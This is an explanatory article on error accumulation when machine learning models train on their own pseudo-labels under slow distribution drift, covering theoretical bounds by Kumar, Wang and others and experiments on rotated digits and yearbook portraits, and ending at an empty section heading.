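# Error accumulation when models label their own data under slow distribution drift

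## What does it mean for a model to label its own data while the data drift?

In self-training, a machine learning model labels unlabelled data and then trains on those labels as if they were correct. Engineers use it because raw data are easy to get and human labelling is slow. It can also keep a model current when new data stop resembling the data it learned from, a change that statisticians call distribution shift, or drift when it unfolds over time. However, some of the model's labels are wrong, and the model trains on them before it labels the next batch. If error grows from round to round as a result, researchers call this error accumulation.

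American yearbook photographs are an example of data that drift slowly. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015), in *A Century of Portraits*, gathered 37,921 front-facing portraits of high-school seniors from yearbooks dated 1905 to 2013. The format stays nearly constant while the faces change. Smiles broaden, the finger waves of the 1930s give way to the bobs and winged flips of the 1960s, and glasses change shape. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, used the collection as a test. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) learns to tell male from female students on the 2,000 earliest portraits, which are labeled and were taken up to 1935. It then has to do the same for 2,000 portraits from 1969 to 1973. The 14,000 portraits from the years in between are unlabeled.

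Even the "true" labels here are partly machine-made, because Ginosar and colleagues sorted the portraits with their own classifier and paid crowd workers to decide the difficult cases.

### One round of the loop

A domain is the distribution that inputs and their true labels come from at one time or place. The labelled portraits up to 1935 sample the source domain, those of 1969 to 1973 the target domain, and the years between supply a string of intermediate domains. In symbols these are P₀ for the source, P₁ to P_{T−1} for the intermediate domains and P_T for the target. A model's error rate on a domain is the fraction of examples from it that the model labels wrongly:

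Err(θ, P) = Pr[prediction of θ on X ≠ Y], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Computing this number takes true labels. On the intermediate domains nobody has any, so the loop runs without a reading of its own error.

Take a model θ₀, fitted to the labelled source portraits, and a batch S₁ of unlabelled portraits from the years just after. The model gives each portrait a score, say 0.8 for "female". That score can serve as the label just as it stands, and it is then a soft pseudo-label, four parts female to one part male. Or one can round it to plain "female", a hard pseudo-label, and the doubt drops out of the training data. Kumar and colleagues use hard labels and call the rounding label sharpening. An ordinary training run then fits a new model, θ₁, to the portraits in S₁ and their pseudo-labels, by minimising the average penalty for disagreeing with them. Next θ₁ labels the batch S₂, and the cycle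 repeats:

θₜ = ST(θₜ₋₁, Sₜ), where ST stands for one round of labelling and refitting.

Run through every domain in order, this is gradual self-training. The human labels take part only in fitting θ₀.

The old model already gives exactly the labels that the new model has to learn, so a round of self-labelling can leave the predictions unchanged. Kumar and colleagues show that this can happen if training puts no limit on the size of the model's weights. One optimal solution is then the old model with its weights scaled up, which makes the same prediction on every input. A limit on the weights (a form of regularisation) rules out this solution. The new model then has to place its boundary where it leaves a wide gap between the two labelled groups, so if the groups have moved, the boundary follows them.

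Whether the new model learns θ₀'s mistakes depends on how they are distributed. Suppose that θ₀ mislabels 60 portraits in a batch of 2,000, and nothing in the batch marks them as wrong. If they are scattered among portraits that mostly have the right label, a simple boundary cannot fit them, and the new model will label many of them correctly. If they share a feature, such as a new short haircut that θ₀ labels as male, a boundary can fit them quite well, and the new model learns the mistake.

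### What can drift

How far the loop can follow a change depends on what has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct label for any given input does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that later receives only cartoons.

Class frequencies can also shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. More people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer. Because the detector still relies on the summer rate when it classifies ambiguous X-rays, the true rate is probably above 5%, and a model trained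 on the detector's labels would learn too low a rate.

The correct labelling may also shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern in a chest X-ray that once counted as bacterial pneumonia but might, after 2020, count as COVID-19 pneumonia. This change in the correct label for the same input is concept drift in the narrow sense, which is the sense that matters for self-training. Writers on data streams often use the term more broadly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and calls the narrow kind "real" drift.

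Cerqueira and colleagues also note that a change in the inputs can be detected without labels, whereas detecting a change in the correct labelling typically takes labelled data. Dive into Deep Learning shows why with an extreme example in which the correct labels for cats and dogs swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. No number of unlabelled pictures could reveal the swap. A self-training loop would keep assigning the old labels, which would be consistent with its earlier predictions but now always wrong.

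Self-training can sometimes adapt when the correct label for an input changes, because the distribution of inputs may change too. Kumar and colleagues allow the best boundary to differ at every step, so both classes can move until a region of the input space that once held one class holds the other. This movement is visible in the inputs, so self-training can use it to adapt. Self-training is completely unable to track a label change only if the change leaves the distribution of inputs the same.

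### Why slow drift is a case of its own

Suppose the two classes form clouds of points, with a straight boundary between them and a clear gap on either side. If every point moves by less than the gap, no point crosses the boundary, and the old model labels the whole new batch correctly. Refitting on these labels puts the boundary back in the middle and restores the gap, so the same argument applies to each later step. But after enough small moves, each cloud may be where the other began, and the original classifier would then label every point wrong.

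Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which two steps are enough for that. Self-training directly on the target does not help in this example, because the classifier's pseudo-labels are wrong from the start. Intermediate data make the problem tractable. On the portraits too, self-training through the years in sequence reached 84% accuracy, compared with 77% for self-training directly on the target. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, describe the strategy as divide and conquer, in which one large shift is split into several that are small enough to handle.

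Real classes are seldom cleanly separated, so the model mislabels some examples at every step. Published guarantees differ on how these errors build up. The upper bound on error grows exponentially with the number of steps in Kumar and colleagues' analysis, but roughly in proportion to the number of steps in He and colleagues'.

Kumar and colleagues measure the size of a shift with the Wasserstein-infinity distance, applied to each class separately. This is, loosely, the farthest that any single point has to move when one distribution turns into the next. If the data went from the 1930s to the 1970s by mixing a growing share of 1970s portraits into the 1930s ones, the mix would change slowly, but each new portrait would still be forty years from the old ones. That shift is large by the Wasserstein-infinity measure, and Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training did not help with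 it.

The term "gradual drift" has more than one meaning. In the data-stream literature, as Cerqueira and colleagues describe it, "gradual" drift means that two distinct concepts coexist for a while, and continuous evolution is called "incremental" drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports, however, that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift. In work on self-training, gradual drift means many steps that are each small as measured by a stated distance.

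A lot of real-world drift seems to be continuous. Sensors age, traffic camera lenses wear, and the neural signals that reach a brain-machine interface change within a day. Collecting new human labels at every step is rarely practical in such settings.

### Where self-training comes from

The idea of a machine labelling its own data predates the concern about drift. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown but fixed pattern. The machine converges on the optimal detector when it learns from a teacher, and performs almost as well when it learns from its own output instead.

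Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) used repeated self-labelling to separate the senses of ambiguous words. For "plant", it started with 7,538 occurrences and two seed words. It labelled the 82 occurrences near "life" as living plants and the 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. It then repeatedly trained a classifier on the labelled occurrences, applied it to the rest, and added those it labelled with enough confidence to the training set. The method also used the rule that a word tends to keep one sense within a document. It averaged 96.5% accuracy over twelve words, compared with 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples without that rule.

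Yarowsky already considered what happens to early mistakes. The algorithm kept an example in the training set only while the classifier's confidence in it stayed above the threshold, so later evidence could remove a mislabeled example, and Yarowsky reports that it typically did. But some strong clues became entrenched as evidence for the wrong label. To counter this, the algorithm widened the stretch of text it used and varied the threshold at random.

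The term "pseudo-label" comes from *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), which applied the method to deep neural networks. The method treats the network's most probable class for each unlabelled example as the true one, and chooses it again at every weight update. With 600 labelled handwritten digits and the remaining training digits unlabelled, this cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee kept mistakes in check by giving the pseudo-labels no influence on training at first, increasing it slowly, and keeping the human-labelled digits in the training data throughout. Gradual self-training does not keep the original labelled data, because current portraits no longer look like the labelled ones from 1935.

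### Three loops

The portrait classifier belongs to the first of three loops in which a model learns from its own output. Its inputs come from the world, and the model supplies only their class labels. The world drifts, usually not because of the model, but sometimes the model's decisions contribute. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model favours applicants who wear Oxford shoes. Before long, all of the lender's applicants wear them.

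In the second loop, the model writes the data as well as the labels. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so the label for any stretch of text is the word that follows it. When an earlier model wrote the text, both the stretch and its label are machine-made. The training data would drift even if human writing stayed the same, because each generation of models learns from whatever distribution the last one produced. In the portrait case, a fresh batch of photographs at least shows how students look now, whereas purely machine-made text gives a model no new evidence of how people write.

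One of the training methods in the third loop is fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, Ginosar and colleagues took a network trained on a large, general collection of images and fine-tuned it on yearbook portraits to estimate the year a photograph was taken.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of correct answers. The model produces an output, and a rule, a person or another model gives that output a number called a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

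In preference training, a person or a model compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model being trained towards the preferred kind of answer, either directly or through a separate reward model fitted to the comparisons.

In the third loop, the model acts as the judge by scoring answers or picking the better one, and its judgement serves as the label. The answers drift because training changes them. If the judge is the current version of the model, its standard can drift too, and a rising score may then mean either better answers or a more lenient judge. A portrait's label could in principle be checked against the facts about the student who sat for it, but for many requests to a language model there is no such record of which answer is better.

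Information from outside a loop that can keep its labels from straying is often called an anchor. Yarowsky used the word for the seeds, which tied the two groups of examples to the intended senses from the start. Lee's labelled digits did the same at every update. For a model that grades its own answers, the anchor might be a set of human verdicts, or a frozen earlier copy of the model that judges the answers while the current model changes.

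## Why does a small labelling error grow, and how fast can it grow?

A simple model of the loop writes the error rate after round t as e(t) and supposes that

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b.

Here a is how many points of new error each point of old error causes, and b is the error that a round adds regardless of the old model's errors, for example because the data shifted or the batch was small. Suppose the error starts at 4% and b is one percentage point.

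| Rounds | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 9% | 17.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 14% | 50.7% |

If a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 2% in this example, regardless of its starting value. If a is 1, the error grows by b every round. If a is above 1, the error grows by more each round, and with two classes the model in the last column is no better than random guessing after ten rounds.

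In a real loop, a varies with where the mistakes lie. For the 60 mislabelled portraits in the earlier example, a is close to 0 if the mistakes are scattered and close to 1 if the people in those portraits all have short hair. If short hair then comes into fashion, the same mistake affects more portraits every year, and a rises above 1.

Labels from outside the loop can keep a below 1. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (Pandey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the recursion to a system that outlines organs in medical scans and objects in street scenes. A teacher network labels new images, and a student network learns from those labels, with weight γ, and from a few human labels, with weight 1 − γ. The teacher is a running average of past students and keeps a fraction α of itself at each update. Its error then follows the recursion with a = α + (1 − α)γ, which is below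 1 as long as the human labels have any weight. The error eventually settles at the level that the human labels alone would give, but this can take a long time. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.99, a is 0.999, and the distance to that level halves about every 690 updates. With γ = 1, there are no human labels, a is 1, and the initial error never goes away.

Pandey and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that errors mix in these proportions. This is a strong assumption. In their extension to filtered pseudo-labels, the error settles at the same level even if every accepted pseudo-label is wrong.

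Errors also grow faster when they push in the same direction every round. With a = 1, a decision boundary pushed 0.2 units to the left each round is 20 units off after 100 rounds. If the pushes are instead independent, average zero and have a typical size of 0.2, most of them cancel, and the typical distance after T rounds is 0.2·√T, or 2 units after 100 rounds. With a = 0.9, both kinds of error level off, at 2 units for the constant push and about 0.46 for the random ones. Sampling error from finite batches is mostly random, and larger batches reduce it. A systematic error, such as labelling people with short hair as male, pushes the boundary the same way each round, and more unlabelled portraits don't reduce it.

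### How a model confirms its own mistakes

Self-training tends to turn random errors into persistent bias. Suppose that a network gives a portrait of a woman a score of 0.6 for "male". Rounding turns the score into the label "male", and a flexible network can fit that label, after which the score may rise to 0.9. The next round is then even less likely to change the label. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2020) use the term "confirmation bias" for a network's overfitting to wrong labels that it predicted itself. They reduced it by training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes single labels harder to memorise, and by keeping a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every batch.

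Many methods keep only the pseudo-labels in which the model is confident. This removes many mistakes when the new data resemble the old, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong. Under a distribution shift, many labels can be wrong even above a high confidence threshold. *Confidence Regularized Self-Training* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2019) traces the spread of errors to such overconfident labels.

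### When self-training removes errors

The same loop often makes a model better, as it did for Yarowsky and Lee. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen, Chen and Ma, 2020) gives conditions that guarantee improvement. Two inputs are neighbours if a small alteration, such as a slight crop or change of brightness, can turn them into nearly the same picture. The central condition, called expansion, is that adding all the neighbours of any small enough set of examples from one class multiplies the set's probability by at least c.

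Now let the set be the examples that the old model mislabelled. Because the set expands, most of the inputs around it carry correct labels. Wei and colleagues also penalise the new model for treating neighbours differently. To keep the old mistakes, the model would have to contradict the many correct labels nearby or break consistency between neighbours, and it is cheaper to overrule the mistakes. If c is above 3 and the old model mislabels less than a third of each class, then

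new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · old error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where μ is the share of inputs that have a neighbour of a different class. This is the recursion again, with a = 2/(c − 1), which is below 1. For c = 5 one round at least halves the error, apart from the μ term. If the conditions held in every round, the error would settle at no more than 5μ.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and covers one round of training. The source of the pseudo-labels does not matter, so the old model may come from a different domain, provided it still labels more than two thirds of each class correctly in the new one. Expansion is the condition that is hard to check. It fails if the mislabelled examples form a cluster whose only neighbours are its own members, because they then have no correctly labelled neighbours.

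*Keep It on a Leash* (2025), a paper on data with very unequal class sizes, gives a different guarantee. Its theorem shows that the model's error can fall as accepted pseudo-labels enlarge the training set, provided that the share of wrong pseudo-labels falls or stays constant. That condition may not hold when the data drifts.

### The cost of one step under drift

Kumar and colleagues do not assume expansion. Their main theorem covers linear classifiers, which score an input by adding a constant to a weighted sum of its features, then use the sign of the score as the label. The length of the weight vector is at most R, so moving an input by a distance d changes its score by at most R·d.

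They measure mistakes with the ramp loss. An input's loss is 0 if its score is at least 1 on the correct side, 1 if the score is on the wrong side, and falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. The average loss L is thus never below the error rate, and it also counts inputs the model gets right by a narrow margin.

Let P be the old domain and Q the new one, and let ρ be the Wasserstein-infinity distance between them, taken for each class. The theorem requires that ρ be smaller than 1/R, that the two classes keep their shares of the data, and that the average squared length of the inputs be at most B². A model θ labels n examples from Q, and training on them yields θ′. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

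L(θ′, Q) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L(θ, P) + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n.

The term α* is the loss of the best linear classifier for Q, and the last term is sampling error, which vanishes with unlimited data.

The proof first bounds the fraction of inputs that can be mislabelled after drift. A shift of ρ changes a score by at most ρR, so only inputs already on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the correct side with a score below ρR, can be mislabelled. Each has a loss of at least 1 − ρR, so if the average loss is L, they make up at most L/(1 − ρR) of the data. For ρR = 0.1 and L = 0.001, this bound is about 0.0011, or one label in 900.

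The factor 2 comes from counting these wrong labels twice. The best classifier for Q has loss α* on the true labels, and its loss on the pseudo-labels is higher by at most the share of wrong labels. The trained model fits the pseudo-labels at least as well as that classifier does, but its loss on the true labels can exceed its loss on the pseudo-labels by the same share.

Applied to one step after another, the theorem gives a bound that grows by the factor β = 2/(1 − ρR) per step. If the source model has loss α₀, and no domain's best classifier does worse than that, then after T steps and with unlimited data

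L ≤ β^(T+1) · α₀.

The extra power of β absorbs the α* terms. With ρR = 0.1, β is 2.22, and a source loss of 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.12 after five steps, 0.59 after seven and 1.3 after eight. The last bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

This theorem limits how much the loss can grow, but it cannot show that self-training reduces it, because the factor in front of the old loss is never below 2. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on detecting malware as it evolves, incorrectly cites the theorem as showing that self-training can iteratively reduce error under gradual drift.

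### A case in which the loss multiplies

A bound may be pessimistic only because its proof is loose. So Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of domains in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited data.

The inputs are points on a line, and R is 1. Half of the data are negatives, all at −10, and most of the positives are at 1. The source model's score is the position x, so its boundary is at 0. A small group of positives, say 1% of the data, lies just to the left of the boundary, and the model labels them as negative.

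In the next domain, another 0.5% of the data moves from 1 to 0.5. The model still labels these points correctly, but they are now close to the boundary. One domain later they have crossed it and are mislabelled too. The points that were already mislabelled, with their negative labels, keep the boundary from moving. Then 1% of the data makes the same two moves, then 2%, and so on. The mislabelled share rises from 1% to 1.5% after two steps, then to 2.5%, 4.5% and 8.5%, and reaches 16.5% after ten steps. A classifier with its boundary at −5 would have had no loss on any of the domains.

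The positions in Kumar and colleagues' preprint need correcting, because it places the misread group at −0.1. The loss on the first batch of pseudo-labels is then 1.15α₀ if the boundary stays at 0 but only α₀ if it moves to −0.5, so training would move it and the mistakes would disappear. With the group at −0.49, the loss from keeping the boundary at 0 falls to 0.76α₀, and the ten steps above work. The points then have to shift 0.99 units, just within the limit of 1. Smaller shifts also work, but the error grows more slowly. If the points stop at 0.3 and then cross to −0.4, each shift is 0.7 units and the misread share can grow by half every two steps.

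So the loss can grow exponentially, though not at the rate in the bound. For hops of 0.7, the bound allows 6.7-fold growth per step, while the construction produces 1.2-fold growth. This analysis leaves open how fast the loss can grow in the worst case under slow drift, such as ρR = 0.1.

The misread group is also an island in the sense of Wei and colleagues' theory. It has no correctly labelled points around it, so nothing in the batch contradicts its labels.

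### Milder cases

If the data do not drift, Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss after T rounds is at most (T + 1)·α₀. For α₀ = 0.001 and five rounds, this bound is 0.006, compared with 0.12 in the example with drift.

The proof also tracks the model's average ramp loss when its own labels count as correct, which is large when many inputs lie near the boundary. Retraining on an unchanged distribution can never raise this quantity, and a single round can add no more than this amount to the true loss. The number of inputs that can go wrong is therefore limited from the start, but drift can add more, as it does with the points at 0.5 in the construction. Self-training can do harm even without drift. In another example by Kumar and colleagues, one round nearly doubles the loss, which would not have risen if the model had been left alone.

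Self-training does much better if each class forms a round Gaussian cloud. Kumar and colleagues centre the two clouds at μ and −μ. They assume that each centre stays at least some distance D from the origin and moves by at most D/4 per step. The source model's weights must also lie within 1/4 of the optimal ones, which for weight vectors of length 1 allows an angle of about 14 degrees between them. Under these conditions, and with unlimited unlabelled data, every step produces the optimal weights for the current domain. Each step therefore removes the error left by the previous one, so a is effectively 0.

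This works because of the shape of the clouds. The model is trained to find the direction that leaves the fewest inputs close to its boundary. Kumar and colleagues pair each input with its mirror image to show that the optimal direction beats all others nearby. Other good directions may exist farther away, so they keep each update within 1/2 of the old weights. They also assume that training finds the best direction in this range, but leave open whether ordinary self-training does. Real classes are seldom round clouds, so the result is best read as proof that exponential growth is not inevitable.

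In *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Saberi and colleagues train the classifier to perform well on every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the data. They define a single "compatibility" measure that determines how errors spread along the sequence. The error can grow exponentially, grow linearly or vanish, depending on how tightly the family of possible distributions is constrained.

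### Limited weights, hard labels and bounded penalties

Kumar and colleagues' guarantee depends on three ingredients of their method, one of which is a limit, R, on the size of the weights. Without it, retraining can leave every prediction unchanged. The limit also keeps the data at a distance of up to 1/R from the boundary, which leaves a margin for the next step of drift. Regularisation matters less in ordinary supervised learning as the data grow, but here the theory requires it even with unlimited data, because it prepares the model for a domain it has not yet seen.

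Rounding the labels also makes it possible for training to change the model. Suppose the old model gives an input a probability of 0.8 of being positive, and the new model trains on that soft label with the logistic loss. The loss is lowest when the new model also outputs 0.8. The same holds for every input, so the old model is already optimal and training may change nothing. A hard label of 1 is higher than the old model's output, so training on it can shift the boundary. However, rounding also turns a guess at 0.51 into a certainty. Zou and colleagues' remedy for overconfident labels does the opposite and restrains confidence. It addresses the risk that a model becomes confident in its own mistakes, while rounding addresses the risk that it fails to follow the drift.

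The third ingredient is a cap on the penalty for any single input. The more common hinge loss keeps rising the farther an input lies on the wrong side. In one version of a two-dimensional example from Kumar and colleagues, the model mislabels 1% of the inputs, and these lie 99 times as far out along the second axis as the rest. Because the hinge loss has no cap, their pull along that axis exactly cancels the pull of the other 99%. The model therefore keeps relying on the first axis, along which the classes are about to swap places, and two steps later every label is wrong. The ramp loss limits the penalty for each such outlier to 1. However, Kumar and colleagues add that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is much easier to minimise.

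### What a linear bound does and does not promise

The bound of He and colleagues, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, goes back to earlier work by some of the same researchers. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found the exponential bound too pessimistic, because experiments had shown that a fairly large number of intermediate domains helps. Leaving out smaller terms, they prove that

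target error ≤ source error + O(TΔ + T/√n),

where Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains, and "error" means the average of whatever loss is in use. Their analysis admits many loss functions and several versions of the distance. One of these, W₁, is the average distance that the data have to move, with inputs and labels both counted. The product TΔ is the length of the path from source to target. For data in the form of graphs, *Pave Your Own Path* contains a bound of the same kind, in which the target error is proportional to the length of the path.

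The term T/√n adds up the sampling errors from all rounds as if they were all in the same direction. If the errors were independent and unbiased, their sum would grow only as √T, but a worst-case bound must also hold when they are not.

The proof rests on a lemma about a fixed classifier h. If its score changes by at most R per unit of distance, and the loss by at most k per unit, then its losses on two domains differ by at most

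k·√(R² + 1) · W,

where W is the distance between the domains. Nothing in this lemma involves adaptation. Apply it to the source model itself, frozen, with the source as one domain and the target as the other. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between them is at most the length of any path, so

target error of the frozen model ≤ its source error + k·√(R² + 1) · TΔ.

So a model that never updates satisfies the same kind of bound as the adapted one, without the sampling term. The linear bound limits how much harm gradual self-training can do, but it gives no reason to expect self-training to do better than leaving the model unchanged.

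In one step of the proof, Wang and colleagues compare the new model with the old one by assuming that the two agree on every example in the batch. This is the case where self-training reproduces the old model's labels and scores, as it may with soft labels. The calculation therefore omits the benefit that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which the boundary moves back to the middle of the gap. In their two-step example, the frozen model ends up wrong on every input. This does not violate the linear bound, because the bound exceeds 1 for a path that long.

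The linear bound is consistent with the construction in which the error multiplies, because the two analyses measure drift differently. In the construction, the farthest-moving point never travels more than 0.99 units in a step, but the number of points that travel doubles every two steps, and so does the average distance W₁. Over ten steps, 15.5% of the data moves 1.49 units in total, which gives a path length of about 0.23, most of it from the last few steps. The error is proportional to the path length, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the linear bound used the distance moved by the farthest-moving point instead of W₁, every second step would have a length of 0.99, and the bound would exceed 1 almost at once.

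"Linear in the number of steps" applies to a drift whose average speed stays constant. A drift that affects a growing share of the population can be slow by Kumar and colleagues' measure and still speed up by Wang and colleagues' measure.

Wang and colleagues also derive the number of steps that minimises their bound. If L is the distance from source to target and Δmax is a cap on the average step length, it is

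T* = max{ L/Δmax, Õ( (1/(1 + Δmax·√n))^(2/3) ) },

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from these, the second expression is never more than 1, so the first one usually decides. For L = 1 and Δmax = 0.1 the answer is ten steps. The formula amounts to taking as few steps as the cap permits, along the shortest path available. Without a cap, the bound would favour a single jump to the target, which is the strategy that fails completely in the two-step example. In Wang and colleagues' experiments the target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. The bound accounts for the rise through the accumulating sampling term. The fall must come from something the bound leaves out, most likely that a model labels a nearby domain more accurately than a distant one.

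### Leaving out the doubtful labels

The theorems of Kumar and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues assume that the model trains on every label it assigns. In practice, many systems discard the doubtful labels, and Kumar and colleagues themselves dropped the least confident 10% of images at each step of their main experiments. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2026) includes this filtering in the theory. Its bound has separate terms for the domain shift, the sample size and the regularisation, as well as a penalty for the inputs that the model rejects and the error rate among the labels it accepts. A stricter confidence threshold raises the rejection penalty and, if confidence is informative, lowers the error rate. Under "mild conditions", both of these terms accumulate only logarithmically over the rounds.

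Logarithmic growth is much slower than linear growth. If every round adds a term of the same size, the sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For the sum to grow like a logarithm, the terms have to shrink roughly as 1/t in round t. If 1% of the accepted labels are wrong in the first round, that share would have to fall to about 0.1% by the tenth round and 0.01% by the hundredth. The errors would then add up to 2.9 points after ten rounds and 5.2 after a hundred, compared with 10 and 100 at a constant 1%. The rejection penalty would have to shrink in the same way, so a filter that always discards a tenth of the data would not be enough if each discarded tenth adds the same penalty.

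This analysis relies on one of two assumptions to keep the accepted labels clean. Either the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure, or few inputs lie close to the boundary, so that a margin filter removes most of the errors. Much of the result therefore depends on whether the assumption still holds as the data drifts, and nobody can check calibration directly without true labels.

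In the corrected version of the doubling construction, a filter that drops the least confident tenth of the points would help. The misread points at −0.49 have the scores closest to zero, so the filter removes them in the first round, along with the labels that hold the boundary in place. If the same points lay at −3, the model would be confident about them, and the filter would keep their wrong labels.

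## How well does self-labelling follow a slow drift in practice?

In experiments, gradual self-training loses accuracy over a long drift, but usually far less than the worst-case bounds allow. Kumar and colleagues ran the first systematic tests. Besides the yearbook portraits, they used rotated images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The source set had 5,000 labelled digits at angles of 0 to 5 degrees. It was followed by 42,000 unlabelled digits, each rotated slightly further than the one before, and then a target set at 55 to 60 degrees. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not track a single digit as it rotated.

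The classifier was a small neural network. In each round it labelled 2,000 images, dropped the 10% it was least confident about, and trained on the rest. A third, synthetic dataset had two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, whose centres and shapes changed over ten steps. The table gives accuracy on the target, averaged over five runs.

| | Gaussian clouds | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
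| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled method uses the same unlabelled images as the gradual one, so the last two rows differ only in whether the model trains on the images in order. Training in order raises accuracy by 50 percentage points on the digits and by five on the portraits. Part of the portrait gap depends on training time. When Kumar and colleagues trained every method for 50% more passes over the data, the accuracy of self-training on the target alone rose to 80.7%, while that of the gradual method stayed at about 84%.

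The source models misclassified 2% to 3% of new images from their own domain. On the digits, the error grew from that level to 12% over 21 rounds, a little under half a percentage point per round. If it had doubled every round, as the bound for linear classifiers permits, it would have passed 50% within five rounds. On the portraits, the error grew faster, from 2% to 16% in seven rounds, or about two points per round. The proportion of girls among the portraits also changes over the years, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

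Error grew faster when Kumar and colleagues ran the portrait test further forward in time, with 20,000 intermediate portraits instead of 14,000. Gradual self-training then reached only 60.6% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. It still beat self-training on the target (56.5%) and on the pooled data (57.4%). Accuracy fell 23 points over the three additional rounds, more than over the first seven. Some of that loss may be because the later portraits are harder to classify with any method.

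### Regularisation and hard labels

The theory predicts that self-training without regularisation or hard labels will barely change the model. Kumar and colleagues tested this with an ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes. They started from source models trained without regularisation, so the full method scored slightly lower than in the main experiment.

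| | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Without regularisation | 45.8% | 76.5% |
| With soft labels | 44.1% | 80.1% |

To remove the regularisation, they switched off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals. Both weakened versions still did better than no adaptation, but on the digits their results were closer to the unadapted model's than to the full method's. This looks more like a failure to follow the drift than a build-up of new mistakes.

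More data did not make up for missing regularisation. In another test, Kumar and colleagues rotated a fixed set of digits 3 degrees at a time, up to 60 degrees. With 2,000 digits, the regularised network reached 93.1% accuracy and the unregularised one 55.7%. With 20,000 digits, the figures were 87.4% and 55.1%. The gap narrowed from 37 to 32 points only because the regularised network did worse. This agrees with the theory, which requires regularisation even with unlimited data.

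Filtering out low-confidence labels mattered less. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 80.3% on the digits and from 83.8% to 81.7% on the portraits.

### A path that is gradual only on average

The most instructive result is a case where gradual self-training failed. Kumar and colleagues kept the same source and target digits but replaced the path between them with 20 new domains. The first contained 5% strongly rotated digits (55 to 60 degrees) and 95% nearly upright ones, the second contained 10% strongly rotated digits, and so on up to 100%. Although neighbouring domains differed in only one image out of 20, gradual self-training reached just 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training directly on the target.

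The source model labels only about a third of the strongly rotated digits correctly. On the original path, it first gets digits rotated by 8 or 10 degrees, labels most of them correctly, and learns from them how to label digits at 12 degrees. The mixed path lacks these intermediate rotations. Wrong labels make up only about 3% of its first batch, but nothing in the later batches corrects them, and by the last domain about two thirds of all labels are wrong.

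So for self-training, a drift is gradual only if individual examples change little. If a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time, for example, the overall mix of images changes slowly, but each image from a new scanner may look quite unlike the old ones. An engineer who monitored only the proportion of images from each scanner could mistake this for a drift that self-training can follow.

Even on a suitable path, someone has to decide how many steps to take. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of examples per step on four datasets. The first was rotated digits, and the second was digits whose pixel values shifted from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 1 to 2. The third was the portraits, with a longer path that ended with photos from 2010 to 2013. The fourth, Cover Type, is a table of 500,000 forest plots with 54 features each, used to predict the type of tree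 cover. They sorted the plots by distance to water and used the nearest 50,000 as the source and the farthest 50,000 as the target.

For each batch size, the target error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. It eventually rose even though each step added a new batch and longer runs therefore had more data. Kumar and colleagues' digit experiment was probably on the falling part of such a curve, because halving the batch size, which doubled the number of rounds, raised accuracy from 87.9% to 90.4%. Finding the lowest point requires labels from the target domain, which users of self-training do not have.

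### Newer methods, same benchmarks

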